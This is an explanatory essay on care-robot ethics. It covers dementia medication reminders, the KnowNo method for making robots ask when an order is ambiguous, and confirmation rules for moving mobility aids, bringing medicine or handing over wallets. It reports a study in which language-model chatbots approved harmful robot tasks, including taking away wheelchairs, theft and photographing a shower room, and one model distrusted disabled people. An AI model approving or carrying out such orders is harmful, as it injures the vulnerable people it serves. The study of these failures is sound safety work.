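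### When the patient has dementia

The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. The competence of many people who might get such a robot is less certain. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, which affects nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over. It argues that a robot that schedules medication reminders for people with this condition will need ethical guidance.

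When someone with dementia refuses a pill, she may have considered the decision, she may not recognise the pill, or she may have already taken that dose. If she has already taken it, another reminder is dangerous because she could give in and take a double dose. A robot should therefore check the pill dispenser before repeating the reminder.

A robot can't judge from a short exchange about a pill whether somebody is competent to refuse it. Telling a carer sooner and leaving the judgement to them is more defensible, but it creates work. If 40 residents take medicine three times a day and refuse one dose in 20, the staff get six messages a day and may start to skim them.

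### An order with two meanings

Refusing a pill is a clear answer, but orders to a household robot are often vague. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) worked on robots that plan with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In their example, somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. Language models tend to pick an answer confidently even when it is wrong. The team's method, KnowNo, is meant to make the robot ask for help in such cases.

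The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. The program compares single letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which would distort the scores.

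A score of 0.55 doesn't mean that the option is right 55 per cent of the time. KnowNo deals with this through conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns imperfect scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The developers collect example orders, mark the right answer to each, and list the scores the model gave those right answers, from highest to lowest. The threshold is the score at this position in the list:

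position = (number of examples + 1) × (1 − accepted error rate), rounded up.

In an invented list of 19 examples, the four lowest scores are 0.48, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.08. With an accepted error rate of 10 per cent, the cutoff is the 18th-highest score (20 × 0.9 = 18), which is 0.30. The robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and 0.10 to an unlisted option, the robot keeps both bowls and asks which one the user means.

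| Accepted error rate | Threshold | Options that remain | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | Plastic, metal, unlisted | Asks |
| 10% | 0.30 | Plastic, metal | Asks |
| 20% | 0.48 | Plastic | Puts the plastic bowl in |

The robot would also ask the user if no option reached the threshold. Unlike the feeding robot that weighs each question against the user's workload, it does not consider how many questions the user has already answered.

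Ren's team used 400 examples. They adjusted the threshold to allow for an unlucky selection, so the guarantee holds with 99 per cent probability over the choice of examples. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its least certain step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task. In simulations and on real robots, their method required 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared it with.

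### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo guarantees that the robot completes at least the chosen share of tasks correctly, including those where it had to ask. This holds even with a poor language model, though the robot then asks more questions. The guarantee requires that new orders come from the same mix of situations as the examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot recognises the objects and can carry out the step. A threshold set in tidy test kitchens may not suit a cluttered one. The maker also has to recalibrate after replacing the language model, because a new model gives different scores.

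An average can hide the failures that matter most. A robot that takes 50 orders a day, one of them for medicine, could get every medicine order wrong and still succeed 98 per cent of the time. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) make the related point in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day if it acts as intended 99 per cent of the time.

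Developers could calibrate medicine orders separately, but they would need at least 99 examples of such orders for an error rate of 1 per cent. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. It is simpler to have the robot ask every time, which hardly bothers anyone when there is only one medicine order a day.

KnowNo also measures only whether the robot is unsure what to do next. If a visitor clearly orders the robot to take away a resident's walking frame, one option may get nearly all of the score, and the robot then goes ahead without asking.

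### Harmful orders that are perfectly clear

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models would approve harmful orders. They told each of four chatbots available in December 2023 that it controlled a robot with arms, could talk to people, and received accurate descriptions of its surroundings. Each chatbot then rated a list of tasks twice, once for feasibility alone and once for both feasibility and acceptability. The list included ordinary chores, such as making coffee, and 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids.

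| Failures | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful tasks rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Impossible tasks rated feasible | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Moving people's mobility aids out of their reach was the only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted, and the only one that Copilot accepted at all. The prompt didn't say that the owners had agreed, and without a wheelchair or walking frame they may be unable to go anywhere. Azeem's team cites wheelchair users who compare breaking their wheelchair to breaking their legs.

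The wording of a task strongly affected whether the chatbots accepted it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an order to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. People who give harmful orders are unlikely to describe them as harmful. Asking the chatbots whether a task was acceptable reduced wrong decisions from about a fifth of the total to about an eighth, counting both harmful tasks approved and harmless ones rejected.

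Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails once, much as engineers would ground a new aircraft after a critical part failed in an early test. That standard is sensible for deciding whether a robot may act on any order from anyone. The feasibility ratings are weaker evidence than the acceptability ratings, because a chatbot that calls theft feasible may simply be correct. The team ran each list only once, and no robot acted on the answers.

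The counts also describe chatbots that were available in December 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often current ones would fail. But no model, however capable, can determine from an order to clear away the walking frames whether their owners have agreed.

In a separate test of bias, GPT-3.5, an older model, assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people as partners in a joint task. An assistive robot with that bias might discount orders from the person it is meant to help.

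### Actions that always need confirmation

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), a proposal for a robot in an elderly care home, says that fetching medicines, wallets or medical records can cause ethical problems, whether the order comes from a resident, a staff member or a visitor. It calls for "intelligent disobedience", meaning that the robot should refuse an order with undesirable consequences, explain why, and suggest another solution if there is one.

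Azeem's team is stricter about mobility aids. A robot may take one away only after asking the person who uses it, or if that person's permission is certain. Wilson describes a project in which designers with visual impairments rejected a robot that approached people who seemed to need guidance. They wanted to choose whether and when it would help them.

These sources support a short list of actions that need confirmation every time. They contain less evidence about who should give it, so most of the middle column below follows the principle that the person who would suffer from a mistake should be the one to agree.

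| Action | Who confirms | Whose word is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a wheelchair, walking frame or crutches out of reach | The person who uses them | A carer who wants the floor clear |
| Bringing medicine | The patient, after the robot has checked the prescription | Another resident |
| Handing over a wallet | Its owner | A relative who says the owner agreed |
| Handing over medical records | The patient, unless staff are already entitled to see them | A visitor |
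| Guiding someone who hasn't asked for help | That person | A bystander who thinks they look lost |

A robot that uses KnowNo would ask whoever is supervising it. If that person is a visitor who wants the owner's walking frame removed, the visitor will say yes, and the robot will have confirmed what the order meant without learning whether the owner agrees. The robot has to find the owner and ask a specific question, such as "Shall I take your frame to the hall?" Silence should count as no, and someone who can't speak needs a switch or gesture that works as well as a spoken answer.

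The list should stay short, because people would soon say yes without listening if the robot also asked before moving every cup and cushion. The list also needs an exception for emergencies, so that the robot can push aside a frame that blocks the way out during a fire.

If a user can't make a particular decision, someone with the authority to decide for them can confirm the action. But if the user protests while the robot is carrying it out, the robot should stop and fetch the carer, who can talk to the user and then either do the job in person or leave it undone.
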